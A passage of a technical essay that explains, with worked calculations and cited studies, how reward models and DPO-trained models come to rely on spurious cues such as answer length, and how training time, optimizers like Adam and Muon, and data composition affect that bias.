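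Candès and Sur's separability threshold helps explain what happened. It is about 0.256 when V is 1 for 90% of the examples and −1 for the other 10%, so the shortcut and the noise could separate 1,000 examples without the stable feature only if there were at least about 256 noise features. In a second run with 200 features, the model reached 100% test accuracy, although it still put some weight on the shortcut. With 300 features, separation without the stable feature is possible, but the margins are thin and so require large weights. The exact maximum-margin solution therefore probably relies mostly on the stable feature. If so, the model failed after 50,000 passes in large part because gradient descent approaches its limit slowly.

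### When quality is harder to use

In both of these examples quality is a single clean number, so using it adds little to the weight norm, and without private features the maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) considered data with four kinds of point, one for each combination of label and cue. The maximum-margin classifier gave the cue zero weight no matter how strongly it correlated with the label. They set out to explain why classifiers trained on real images nevertheless rely on such cues.

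They tested this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other. They turned each image into enough random features to make the classes separable, then added one number to represent the background. As they raised the correlation between background and class in the training data from zero to perfect, the maximum-margin classifier did steadily worse on test images with the background reversed.

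This happens because real images vary in difficulty. A classifier needs larger weights to fit more digits by shape alone, perhaps because a bigger sample contains more hard cases. Let w_all be the smallest shape-only weights that fit the whole training set with a margin of one, and w_min the smallest that fit just the minority, where background and class disagree. Because the minority is small, w_min is much smaller than w_all. The classifier can therefore keep its weights smaller by using the background for the majority and shape for the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap in size between w_all and w_min a geometric skew.

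Their bound depends on the ratio r = ‖w_min‖/‖w_all‖. For a background feature of ±1, and leaving out some small corrections, its weight lies between

1 − 2√r and 1/r − 1.

If r is 0.04, the weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the background then lowers a margin by at least 1.2, enough to turn a margin of 1 negative. If r is 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. When r is between about 0.25 and 0.5, the bounds barely constrain the weight, and Nagarajan and colleagues did not intend them as tight estimates. For a reward model with a linear output layer, a developer could estimate r by removing the length direction from the features, then fitting the opposing pairs alone and then the whole set.

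Geometric skew means that a reward model can memorize opposing pairs without relying on meaningless features. These pairs may be easy to fit with features that carry some information about quality, simply because there are so few of them.

Quality may also be noisy and misclassify some training examples. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) analysed this case in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*. A model that relies on a noisy core feature has to memorize every example that the feature misclassifies, which is a fixed fraction of the whole dataset, while a model that relies on a cleaner spurious feature has to memorize only the minority. They prove that relying on the core feature requires weights whose squared size grows with n/σ², where σ is the typical length of the noise vector. For the spurious feature, it grows with the size of the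 minority divided by σ², which has the same form as 4k/m² in the worked example.

When the minority is small enough, the maximum-margin classifier relies on the spurious feature. The theorem requires the minority to be at most one example in 2,001 and to contain at least 100 examples, so the training set has at least 200,000. The spurious feature must also be nearly noiseless. Under these conditions, and with enough noise features, the classifier gets at least two thirds of new examples wrong in its worst group, where a group is a combination of label and cue. A model that has no noise features to memorize with, and is trained to weight all groups equally, has a worst-group error below one quarter.

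Sagawa and colleagues saw the same pattern in image classifiers. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to tell blond hair from other colours, and gender was the spurious cue. The narrowest network misclassified 25.6% of test images in its worst group, while wide networks that fitted the training data perfectly misclassified more than 60%. On Waterbirds, where the background is the spurious cue, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while every model with zero training error had a worst-group error of at least 42.4%. Average accuracy improved with size on both datasets, so it would not have revealed the problem.

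All these models trained on a loss that gave extra weight to the minority groups. The extra weight helped the small models but not the large ones, because multiplying an example's loss by a constant doesn't change the maximum-margin solution. In simulations where the majority and minority groups were the same size, larger models no longer did worse. This agrees with the formula, which gives a share of zero when A equals k.

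Sagawa and colleagues' theorem requires a model to have more parameters than training examples for this to happen, but Puli and colleagues' corollary does not. The worked example suggests that the parameter count is only a proxy for whether the model can fit the opposing pairs with a small increase in weight norm and without disturbing its fit to the other pairs, which is easier with more parameters.

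### A cue that fades too slowly

In the four-point data, the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight, but Nagarajan and colleagues found that gradient descent was still using it after long training. They call this a statistical skew, and it is easy to work out for pairs with difference vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), 90% of them aligned. Late in training, an aligned pair pulls the cue's weight b upwards with a force proportional to e^(−a−b), and an opposing pair pulls it down with a force proportional to e^(−a+b). The two sides balance when

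0.9e^(−b) = 0.1e^(b),

which gives b = ½ log 9, or about 1.10. The weight on quality keeps growing, roughly like log t. The cue's weight is about 17% of quality's at t = 1,000 and still 8% at t = 1,000,000, where t is the number of steps multiplied by the step size. Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version: without geometric skew, the cue's contribution relative to quality's shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, and it shrinks later when the correlation is stronger.

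To isolate this effect in neural networks, they built a control dataset from two copies of the same images, one with the cue matching the label and one with it reversed. They then duplicated the matching copy until it outnumbered the other by ten to one. Duplicates add no new constraints, so the maximum-margin solution stays the same. Networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue, both for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10's object photographs.

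A reward model could pick up a length bias in the same way. If a dataset contains many near-identical aligned pairs, the bias after ordinary training may be much larger than the maximum-margin solution implies. In that case, the bias would not confirm the theory.

### From classification to preference pairs

The mathematics carries over to preference pairs almost unchanged, since Puli and colleagues' model is a logistic regression without an intercept, like a reward model's output layer. The groups are also simpler, because a reward model has only aligned and opposing pairs, while an image classifier with two labels and two backgrounds has four groups.

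Sasaki and Sato use a linear approximation of DPO in which the difference vectors are differences of gradients, so words that the two answers share tend to cancel. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, over 90% of the entries in these vectors were close to zero. Sparse vectors could leave a lot of room for private features, but only if different pairs have their large entries in different places. If the same few parameters matter for every pair, there is much less room than the parameter count suggests.

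The assumptions about the data are harder to transfer. In the worked example, and in the models of Puli and colleagues and of Nagarajan and colleagues, quality determines every label. Human preference labels are much less consistent. Sagawa and colleagues' noisy core feature is a closer match, but in their setting the cue also improves predictions on new data from the same source. Some of its weight would therefore remain at the population optimum, and margins would not explain that part.

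Length also varies by degree, whereas the cues in these models take two values or fall into two narrow clusters. A list fits the theory better because an answer either has one or doesn't. Agreement with the user fits only if the features encode it as a consistent direction across prompts about very different opinions. Otherwise, B is small and the theory predicts little weight on agreement.

The evidence for memorization also comes from classification. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) identified a small set of neurons in large networks that strongly affected accuracy on minority training examples but hardly affected accuracy on majority examples. The networks still did poorly on new minority examples. Ye and colleagues attribute verbosity, sycophancy and tone in reward models to maximizing the margin on spurious features, but their description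 of the mechanism doesn't give a value for B, k or m.

For a linear output layer on frozen features, a support vector machine solver with the intercept switched off can compute ŵ directly from the difference vectors. Length is not a single entry of the hidden state, so its weight can't be read off ŵ. The developer can instead use ŵ to score pairs of answers that differ only in length and pairs that differ only in quality, then compare the average score gaps. Repeating the calculation without the opposing pairs shows how much they reduced the cue's weight. If removing them barely changes the length gap, the solution had memorized them.

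## Allowing for training time, optimizer and architecture

Training approaches the maximum-margin weights only in the limit, and real reward models stop well short of it. They also train with optimizers other than plain gradient descent, and most of them change their features during training. Each difference can shift the weight on a cue such as length.

### How slowly the direction converges

On separable data, as Soudry and colleagues proved, the loss falls like 1/t after t steps. The direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction only like 1/log t, and on a few degenerate datasets the proven rate is slower still. Leaving constants aside, the two rates compare as follows:

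| Steps | Loss (1/t) | Distance from the limiting direction (1/log t) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.14 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.07 |

Increasing training from 10^3 to 10^6 steps divides the loss by a thousand but only halves the distance to the maximum-margin direction. Halving it again would take 10^12 steps. Soudry and colleagues constructed a dataset on which convergence is this slow, so no proof could guarantee a faster rate for every dataset.

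A tiny loss is therefore a poor sign that the weights are near their limit. Soudry and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 passes. Between pass 50 and pass 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the validation error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, because growing weights increase the loss on every image the classifier still gets wrong. A developer who stops when the validation loss starts to rise will stop long before the limit. Soudry and colleagues recommend watching the validation error rate instead. That might not prolong reward model training much, since in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* accuracy on held-out pairs also fell with further passes.

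The direction converges slowly because the gradient shrinks along with the loss. Soudry and colleagues describe follow-up work in which rescaling the gradient at each step improves the rate to log t/√t for the exponential loss. This is about 0.014 after a million steps. Adam, the optimizer used to train most reward models, also rescales gradients, so the 1/log t rate may not apply to it.

### What a single pass can learn

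Most developers train a reward model for one pass over the data. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, calls this common practice and cites examples going back to InstructGPT (2022). The usual reason is to avoid overfitting. *RLBFF* (2025) used one pass because Bradley–Terry models are "known to overfit beyond 1 epoch". *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) tried longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter reward model and got the best results from one pass. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) cites the small size of preference datasets relative to the model's capacity. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, gives the same rule and adds that validation accuracy above 75% often means the model has overfitted to quirks of the labelling.

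Some recipes train for more than one pass over the data. *RewardBench 2* cites several projects that got strong results from two or more passes, including the project that produced the Skywork pairs, and its own experiments covered 120 reward models trained for one, two or three passes. *OR Else* (2026) used three passes over 8,000 pairs to train a small network on top of a frozen language model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) used two passes with smoothed labels. The maximum-margin theorem doesn't apply in that case, because label smoothing gives the loss a minimum at finite weights.

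These runs are short by the theorem's standards. At Nemotron-Cascade's batch size of 256, one pass over 80,000 pairs takes about 312 steps, and log 312 is only 5.7. The three passes in *OR Else* take 3,000 steps, and log 3,000 is about 8.

A single pass also rules out the memorization in the worked example. When training first reaches an opposing pair, the weight on that pair's private feature is still zero, so the feature can't raise the margin. The update then gives the feature some weight, but the pair never comes up again. Length's final weight is therefore the same whether the private features' size m is 6 or 0. With m = 0 and even one opposing pair, the maximum-margin solution would put no weight on length. Any length bias after one pass must come from the average tendency of longer answers to win.

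Early stopping prevents memorization, but it can leave a larger length bias than long training would. At the first step every margin is zero, so every pair counts equally and the weights become proportional to the sum of the difference vectors. With 100 pairs and a length difference of B = 3, length supplies 90% of an aligned pair's margin after this step if one pair opposes the cue, and 76% if 32 pairs do. The corresponding maximum-margin figures for m = 6 are 82% and 21%.

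If the pass is long enough, quality keeps gaining weight while length's contribution to the margin levels off near ½ log(A/k), where A is the number of aligned pairs and k the number of opposing ones. That level is about 2.3 for a ratio of 99 to 1 and 0.4 for 68 to 32. From the second pass on, the private features help fit the opposing pairs, so those pairs limit length's contribution less and it can grow past that level.

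In real datasets, the same answer can appear more than once in a single pass. If labellers ranked four answers to a prompt, each answer can appear in three pairs, so the model can start to memorize it within that pass.

### How far DPO training gets

In the linear approximation of DPO that Sasaki and Sato use, a parameter change Δθ gives pair i a margin of

mᵢ ≈ Φᵢ · Δθ.

Here Φᵢ is β times the gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability minus the gradient of the rejected answer's. There is no constant term because the language model starts out identical to the reference model, which makes every margin zero. Φᵢ therefore takes the place of the difference vector in the logistic regression. If gradient descent takes very small steps, the total parameter change after training time T is

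Δθ(T) = Σ Aᵢ(T) Φᵢ, where Aᵢ(T) = ∫ σ(−mᵢ) dt from 0 to T.

Aᵢ is the total gradient weight that pair i has accumulated. On separable pairs, the support vectors' share of this weight should rise as training approaches the maximum-margin limit. Sasaki and Sato estimated Aᵢ by summing σ(−mᵢ) over the training steps, then calculated the share of the total from the top 10% of 1,000 pairs. The GPT-2 models were trained on HH-RLHF, a human-labelled dataset from Anthropic, and the two larger models were trained on UltraFeedback.

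| Model | Share after one pass | Later | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10.88% | 28.78% (100 passes) | 39.57% (1,000 passes) |
| GPT-2 Medium | 11.02% | 32.32% (100 passes) | 43.70% (1,000 passes) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 11.75% | 41.82% (2 passes) | 52.48% (3 passes) |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 11.23% | 39.92% (2 passes) | 43.77% (3 passes) |

After one pass, the pairs count almost equally. If they counted exactly equally, the top tenth would hold 10% of the total gradient weight. A nearly even spread is almost inevitable this early because every pair starts with a margin of zero and a gradient weight of ½, and no weight can exceed 1. As long as the average weight stays near ½, the top tenth can't hold more than about 20% of the total.

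The larger models reached in two or three passes what took GPT-2 about a thousand, but the amount of training in a pass can vary. Sasaki and Sato give no optimizer or learning rate, and they computed the shares on the 1,000 pairs, which may not be the whole training set.

The jump from 12% to 42% in Llama's second pass is also hard to explain if the figures are running totals. Since no weight can exceed 1, a second pass of equal length could raise the share that far only if the average weight during the first pass was below 0.2, but every pair starts at 0.5. The figures may instead be shares within each pass. In either case, the change comes when the model sees the pairs again, as expected if memorization starts with the second pass.

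Concentration of gradient weight on a few pairs is a sign of the maximum-margin limit but doesn't prove that training is near it. Consider a model that has learned one rule, which ranks 90% of the pairs correctly, and can't memorize the rest. Its loss is lowest at a finite margin of log 9, or 2.2, where each correctly ranked pair has a gradient weight of 0.1 and each wrongly ranked pair has 0.9. The wrongly ranked tenth therefore holds half the total weight, close to Llama's 52%, even though this model isn't drifting toward a maximum-margin solution. A developer can tell the two cases apart by checking whether the pairs with the most weight end up with positive margins, as they would near the maximum-margin limit.

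Another calculation by Sasaki and Sato suggests that GPT-2 was still far from the limit. In separate runs on 100 pairs, they found that the maximum-margin solution could have at most 14 support vectors for GPT-2 Small and 11 for GPT-2 Medium, so the top ten pairs would hold at least 71% and 91% of the weight in the limit, respectively. If the 1,000-pair runs are similar, shares of 40–44% after a thousand passes are well below their limiting values.

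All of this relies on the linear approximation, which Sasaki and Sato say may not hold throughout the training of large models. Their evidence comes from DPO, which has the same loss as a reward model but different features. The measurement needs only the margins, so it would be easy to repeat on a reward model.

### Adam and the largest single weight

Adam divides each weight's update by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients. Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that when every step uses the whole dataset, Adam also tends to a maximum-margin solution, but with a different measure of weight size. Gradient descent finds the weights with the smallest sum of squares that give every pair a margin of at least one, while Adam minimizes the largest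 absolute weight under the same constraint.

This changes the worked example with B = 3 and m = 6. Let v be the size of the largest weight. An aligned pair's margin is a + 3b, where a is the weight on quality and b the weight on length. This margin is at most 4v and must be at least 1, so v must be at least ¼. Setting every weight to ¼ gives aligned pairs a margin of ¼ + ¾ = 1 and opposing pairs a margin of ¼ − ¾ + 6/4 = 1, so this is the solution. Length supplies 75% of an aligned pair's margin, however many opposing pairs there are.

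| Opposing pairs | Length's share, gradient descent | Length's share, full-batch Adam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 75% |
| 8 | 50% | 75% |
| 32 | 21% | 75% |

Each opposing training pair needs a weight of ¼ on its private feature, and adding another weight of that size doesn't raise the maximum weight. Under gradient descent, it would add to the sum of squared weights. A new opposing pair has no private feature, so its margin is −½ and the model misranks it, even if 32 training pairs contradicted the cue.

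Starting from zero, Adam brings the weights to their limiting ratio in its first step, because that step depends only on the sign of each gradient and so moves every weight by the same amount. The gradient increases the weight on length simply because longer answers win more often than they lose. A 75% share would therefore fit both the maximum-margin theory and plain averaging.

Length's share under Adam depends on how the hidden state encodes each feature. Suppose quality occupies nine entries, with a difference of ⅓ in each, instead of one entry with a difference of 1. Length's share under gradient descent doesn't change. Under Adam, quality can now contribute up to 9 × v/3 = 3v, as much as length, so length's share falls to 50%. A cue spread over many entries gains in the same way. For a real output layer, the linear program that tests for separability already computes Adam's solution,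 because it maximizes the smallest margin with every weight between −1 and 1.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that Adam can converge much faster than gradient descent, at a rate that depends on how the learning rate decays. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, their bound on the gap between the current margin and the largest possible one shrinks as 1/t^¼, which is about 0.03 after a million steps. But the bound also grows in proportion to the number of weights. With 4,096 weights, and ignoring the other constants, it drops below 1 only after about 3 × 10^14 steps. Adam may well converge sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will in a training run of ordinary length.

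Adam's solution also depends on batch size. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (Baek, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that Adam with one example per step converges to the same maximum-margin solution as gradient descent on datasets where the entries within each example all have the same absolute value. On ten random points in 50 dimensions, full-batch Adam reached the solution that Zhang and colleagues predict, while the one-example version went in a different direction, closer to gradient descent's. This happens because, with small batches, the running average in Adam's denominator tracks the gradients of separate examples, which can be large even where they cancel in the full gradient. Reward models train on batches of perhaps 8 to 256, a range that neither theorem covers, so the 75% illustrates what Adam can do and is not a forecast.

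Both theorems also omit the tiny constant, usually 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If training never stopped, the gradients would eventually shrink below this constant, and Adam would then behave like gradient descent and converge to the ordinary maximum-margin solution. For features of typical size, the gradients become that small only at margins of about 18, which few training runs reach.

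### AdamW and Muon

Most recent recipes use AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Xie and Li (2024) proved in *Implicit Bias of AdamW* that if full-batch AdamW converges on a convex loss, such as that of a linear output layer, it minimizes the loss subject to a cap of 1/λ on the size of every weight, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. AdamW therefore has a finite target even on separable data. With λ = 0.1 the cap is 10, and in the worked example all the weights end up at the cap if aligned pairs outnumber opposing ones. Length's share is again 75%.

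One pass of fine-tuning stays far below this cap. At Nemotron-Cascade's learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a weight moves by about 0.0006 at most in 312 steps. Weight decay of 0.1 shrinks it by less than 0.01% over the same run, so the difference between Adam and AdamW hardly matters for a run like this.

Muon, a newer optimizer for large language models, treats each layer's weights as a matrix. Ideal Muon rescales each update matrix to have the same strength in every direction in which it acts. Earlier work showed that this maximizes the margin relative to the weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Real implementations approximate the rescaling with a few polynomial steps and add a small constant to the denominator. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, 2026) proved that these two changes alter the direction the weights converge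 to. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the update is almost proportional to the gradient, so practical Muon ends in the same direction as gradient descent.

As with Adam's constant, this describes a very late stage of training. The theorem also requires a very small step size. With the default constant of 10⁻⁷, the standard five polynomial steps and features of size 1, the step size must be below about 10⁻⁹. This condition is sufficient and may not be necessary, but the theorem doesn't establish which solution Muon favours in a short run. For a linear output layer, ideal and practical Muon both tend to the ordinary maximum-margin solution, because the layer has a single row of weights, whose spectral norm is its ordinary length.

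Knowing which margin each optimizer maximizes doesn't tell us which optimizer gives the better reward model. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) makes this point about implicit-bias results in general. For a shortcut, the answer depends on how the features encode quality and the shortcut cue.

### When the features change during training

In a fully fine-tuned reward model, the features also change. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extends the Adam and Muon results to some networks of this kind. Its theorems cover smooth networks in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. They assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that the direction of the parameters converges. The limit then meets the first-order conditions for a maximum margin, but a network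 can have many such limits, with different weights on the same cue. Standard language models don't satisfy the scaling condition exactly, and fine-tuning starts from pretrained parameters that a short run barely changes.

In networks that learn their own features, the worked example's comparison between Adam and gradient descent can reverse. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, trained small networks to tell the handwritten digit 0 from 1 and 2, using images with a patch whose colour revealed the answer. When they swapped the patch colours in the test images, the network trained with Adam got 86% right, compared with 66.6% for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the small-batch version of gradient descent. Adam also did better on the worst-performing group in two text datasets. The misleading cues were negation words in MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence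 contradicts another, and mentions of demographic groups in CivilComments, which asks whether a comment is toxic.

Vasudeva and colleagues attribute this to the features each optimizer learns. SGD tends to settle on the simplest feature that works, while Adam learns a wider range, including complex ones that still work when the cue fails. Their theory assumes unlimited data and a linear loss, so it covers which features a network learns but not maximum-margin drift. In the worked example, the features are fixed and quality is as simple as length, so Adam can't gain an advantage this way. A fine-tuned reward model probably falls between the two settings, because pretraining has already supplied many of the complex features.

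The effect of the learning rate also departs from the linear theory. In Soudry and colleagues' theorem, any sufficiently small step size leads to the same limit. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues trained image classifiers at many learning rates, in most cases until they fitted every training example. Models trained with larger learning rates relied less on misleading cues, up to the point where training broke down. The pattern held for several types of network, including a pretrained transformer fine-tuned with AdamW on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs.

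Barsbey and colleagues suggest that networks usually learn the easy cue first and so misclassify the examples that oppose it. In their account, a large learning rate then quickly increases the size of the network's outputs, which makes the loss on those examples very large. For a reward model that ranks by the cue alone, an opposing pair with a margin of −2 has about 7 times the gradient weight of an aligned pair with a margin of 2. At margins of −5 and 5, the ratio is about 150. If 10% of the pairs oppose the cue, they outweigh the other 90% once the margins pass log 9, or 2.2, and training starts to reduce the weight on the cue. With a small learning rate, the network can memorize the opposing examples before this happens. In support of this explanation, Barsbey and colleagues found that models did better on test images without the misleading correlation when opposing examples had made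 up a larger share of the loss at some point in training.

These experiments used image classifiers that saw their data many times. A reward model trained for one pass at a low learning rate may never reach margins large enough for the effect to appear. A developer could test for the effect by training the same reward model at several learning rates to the same training loss, then comparing the score gaps between answers that differ only in length. If the gaps differ, the learning rate has changed the length bias in a way the maximum-margin solution can't predict.

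## Telling a margin effect from other causes of shortcut learning

Even if a reward model's length bias is about what the maximum-margin calculation predicts, the bias has two main alternative explanations. The length cue may help predict the labels, so a reward model would use it even with unlimited data. Or the cue may be so large or simple that the model learns it before quality, and training stops before quality catches up. Neither explanation requires the model to memorize the pairs that oppose the cue.

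### A cue that predicts the label

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* calculates a cue's weight at the population optimum of DPO. The features are fixed and θ is the change in the weights from the reference model, so a pair with difference vector d has a margin of βθ · d. With β = 1 and reference weights of zero, this is an ordinary reward model with a linear output layer.

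The gradient of the loss, averaged over the whole distribution, is −β E[σ(−βθ · d) d]. When a margin z is small, σ(−z) is close to ½ − z/4. Substituting this gives

gradient ≈ −(β/2) μ + (β²/4) Σθ,

where μ = E[d] is the average difference vector and Σ = E[ddᵀ] contains the average products of its entries. The gradient is zero when

Σθ = (2/β) μ.

A least-squares fit that tries to give every pair a margin of 2 leads to the same equation, which makes the solution easier to picture. With one quality feature and one cue, it gives

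cue weight = (2/β) × (Q μ_cue − R μ_quality) / (QC − R²).

Q and C are the average squares of the quality and cue differences, and R is the average of their product.

A cue such as length can gain weight in two ways. If chosen answers are longer on average, μ_cue is positive and pushes the weight up. If length differences are correlated with quality differences, R is not zero, and length can get some weight even when chosen and rejected answers are equally long on average. That weight can be negative if the chosen answer tends to be longer in pairs with a wide quality gap and shorter in pairs with a narrow one, because penalizing length then makes the margins more equal. By the theorem, either condition "generically" gives the cue a nonzero weight, provided no feature is an exact combination of the others.

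The derivation assumes that the features divide cleanly into quality and cues, and that changing a cue without changing quality would not affect people's preferences. It also assumes margins well below 1, because it approximates σ with a straight line. The approximation is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, but by up to 0.12 for margins up to 2.

### A worked example

Suppose a cue of size B = 3 favours the chosen answer in 90% of pairs. The quality gap averages 1, has variance v, and is independent of whether the pair is aligned or opposing. The average cue difference is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.4. With β = 1 and weights a on quality and b on the cue, the two equations are

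(1 + v)a + 2.4b = 2,
2.4a + 9b = 4.8.

If the quality gap never varies, v = 0 and the solution is a = 2 and b = 0. Quality alone gives every pair a margin of 2, and any use of the cue would make the margins uneven. If v = 0.25, then a = 1.18 and b = 0.22, and the cue contributes 0.66 of an average aligned margin of 1.84, or 36%. This share does not depend on B, because a cue ten times as large gets a tenth of the weight.

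These margins are too large for the approximation to be accurate. A smaller β would not help, because θ would grow to compensate. But if the quality gaps are normally distributed, the exact optimum of the logistic loss is easy to calculate. At that optimum, the weight on quality is 2/v, and the cue adds log 9, or about 2.2, to an aligned margin.

| Variance of the quality gap | Cue's share, small-margin formula | Cue's share, exact optimum |
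|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% (in the limit) |
| 0.05 | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 36% | 22% |
| 1 | 69% | 52% |

The formula gives the right pattern but overstates the cue's share. The two methods nearly agree for a weaker cue, such as lists in the Skywork sample, which favour the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. At a variance of 0.25, both give a share of 7–8%. The maximum-margin calculation for the same cue gave up to 74% when memorizing was very easy, so the shares predicted by the two explanations can differ by a factor of ten.

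### When the cue adds no information

The word "generically" excludes an important special case. Suppose labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to quality, and the reward model's features fully capture that quality. Logistic regression then has the correct form, so with unlimited data it gives length no weight, even if longer answers usually win because they are usually better. In the small-margin formula, the two terms in the numerator cancel.

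So the question for a real dataset is whether the cue still helps to predict the label once the model's quality features are known. It might, either because labellers simply like long answers or because the model measures quality imperfectly and length fills in some of what is missing. In the worked example the cue does help, because at any given quality gap an answer with the cue is more likely to be chosen.

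A margin effect can give weight to a cue that adds no predictive information beyond the other features, as in the setting Puli and colleagues studied. In a real reward model, the margin effect is the part of the cue's weight that neither the population optimum nor unfinished training explains.

### Checks in linear models

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* tests the formula on artificial data with five quality features and five cues. It trains the models on 10,000 pairs for 15,000 steps and runs each experiment 30 times. To check whether the small-margin assumption still holds, it measures the largest margin in a fixed sample of 1,000 pairs at every step.

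The formula's accuracy depended on how the labels were generated. When the difference vectors were drawn directly from a normal distribution with a nonzero mean, margins stayed below 1 and the weights on the cues approached the predicted value. When simulated labellers responded to both quality and the cues, margins went well above 1 and the formula underestimated the cues' weights. Multiplying the prediction by a correction for the flatter loss at large margins made it match again. That correction scales all the weights equally, so it can't change a cue's share. In the worked example, it would leave the predicted share at 36%, although the exact value is 22%.

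In a third set of runs, simulated labellers responded only to quality, but the cues were correlated with it. In this special case, unlimited data would give the cues no weight. The cues' weights rose above the prediction, then drifted down, but were still above it when training ended. A reward model stopped at that point would show a cue bias that neither the population optimum nor a margin effect explains.

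### A cue that training learns first

In the worked example with v = 0.25, the cue accounts for 88% of an average aligned margin after the first step of gradient descent, but only 22% at the exact population optimum. Much of the bias in a briefly trained model could therefore be temporary.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the cue to be learned faster than the quality feature at the start of training. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction α of examples, its strength multiplied by 2α − 1 must exceed the strength of the quality feature. Suppose the cue has strength 3 and the quality feature has strength 1. If the cue agrees with the label 90% of the time, the product is 2.4 and the cue is learned faster. At 65.5% agreement, the product is 0.93 and the quality feature is learned slightly faster. In the two-layer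 networks analysed in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), cues with little noise relative to their signal dominate the output early in training.

The best evidence from preference training comes from Im and Li (2024), in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*. They used DPO to teach Llama-2-7B to answer "Yes" to statements that fit a persona and "No" to statements that don't, with 500 statements of each kind per persona. They call a persona more distinguishable if the average hidden states of the two kinds of statement are further apart. They prove that, under mild conditions, the output weights change by at most 6βηtD in t steps, where D is that distance and η is the learning rate. This upper limit doesn't guarantee that the model learns more distinguishable personas faster. A further theorem does guarantee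 a minimum rate of improvement that rises with D, if the hidden states for each kind of statement vary little.

The experiments followed the same pattern. Among five personas, the loss fell fastest for the most distinguishable, whether training updated only the output layer or the whole model for one pass with AdamW. Mistral-7B behaved similarly.

Im and Li also trained on several personas at once. The first update is proportional to the average of the personas' difference vectors, so they measure each persona's priority by how far this shared update points in its direction. If the difference vectors are at right angles, priority grows with the square of distinguishability, D, so a persona that is 2.4 times as distinguishable gets 5.8 times the priority. In their experiments, the loss fell at very different rates for a pair of personas with a large priority gap, while the loss curves stayed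 close together when the priorities were similar.

These findings may not carry over to length. Each persona had its own statements, so learning one persona couldn't mislead the model about another's labels. The experiments show that models learn some distinctions sooner than others in preference training, but they didn't test whether an easy cue hinders learning of a harder quality feature in the same pair.

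LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) can prioritize a shortcut feature. Each input in their model is a string of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries differ, so neither entry alone reveals it. The third entry is a cue that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. They train a two-layer network with the logistic loss and use fresh examples at every step, so the network cannot memorize them.

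The cue's weight grows exponentially almost from the start. The network soon gets nearly every aligned example right with a large margin, so the gradient from those examples becomes tiny. The true rule depends on the same gradient, so its growth almost stops. If λ shrinks fast enough as the inputs get longer, accuracy approaches 100% on aligned examples and 0% on opposing ones. This happens even when there is enough data to learn the rule if the cue were absent.

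When a fixed share λ of examples opposes the cue, however, the cue's growth stalls once the opposing examples balance the aligned ones, at a margin of about 2.2 for λ = 0.1. In simulations with 100-entry inputs, some neurons began to learn the true rule after about 500 steps, while others kept the cue. For a simplified single neuron, LaBonte and Muthukumar derive the time the rule needs to overtake the cue. If the rule starts with a weight of 0.01, this takes about 13/η steps for λ = 0.1 and 59/η steps for λ = 0.01. The bias therefore lasts much longer when opposing examples are rare, even without memorization.

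Their network learns its features from scratch, and the true rule in their task is much more complex than the cue. A pretrained language model may already have simple features for many aspects of quality, which would shorten the delay. But fine-tuning usually lasts only a few hundred steps, so even a short delay could matter.

### Shortcuts as top kernel directions

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) examines both how fast a network learns a shortcut and how much of the shortcut remains after training. The neural tangent kernel (NTK) measures how much a training step on one example changes the network's output on another. Its eigenfunctions are patterns of output that training can change independently. With squared loss in a very wide network, the error in each pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where λ here is the pattern's eigenvalue, so the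 network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

In a linear network whose data form clusters, directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues. When most examples share a shortcut, they form the largest clusters, so the network learns the shortcut early.

The shortcut can also keep its advantage after training. If the cluster centres are at right angles, the final weight on cluster k's direction has size

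πₖ‖μₖ‖ / (V + πₖ‖μₖ‖²),

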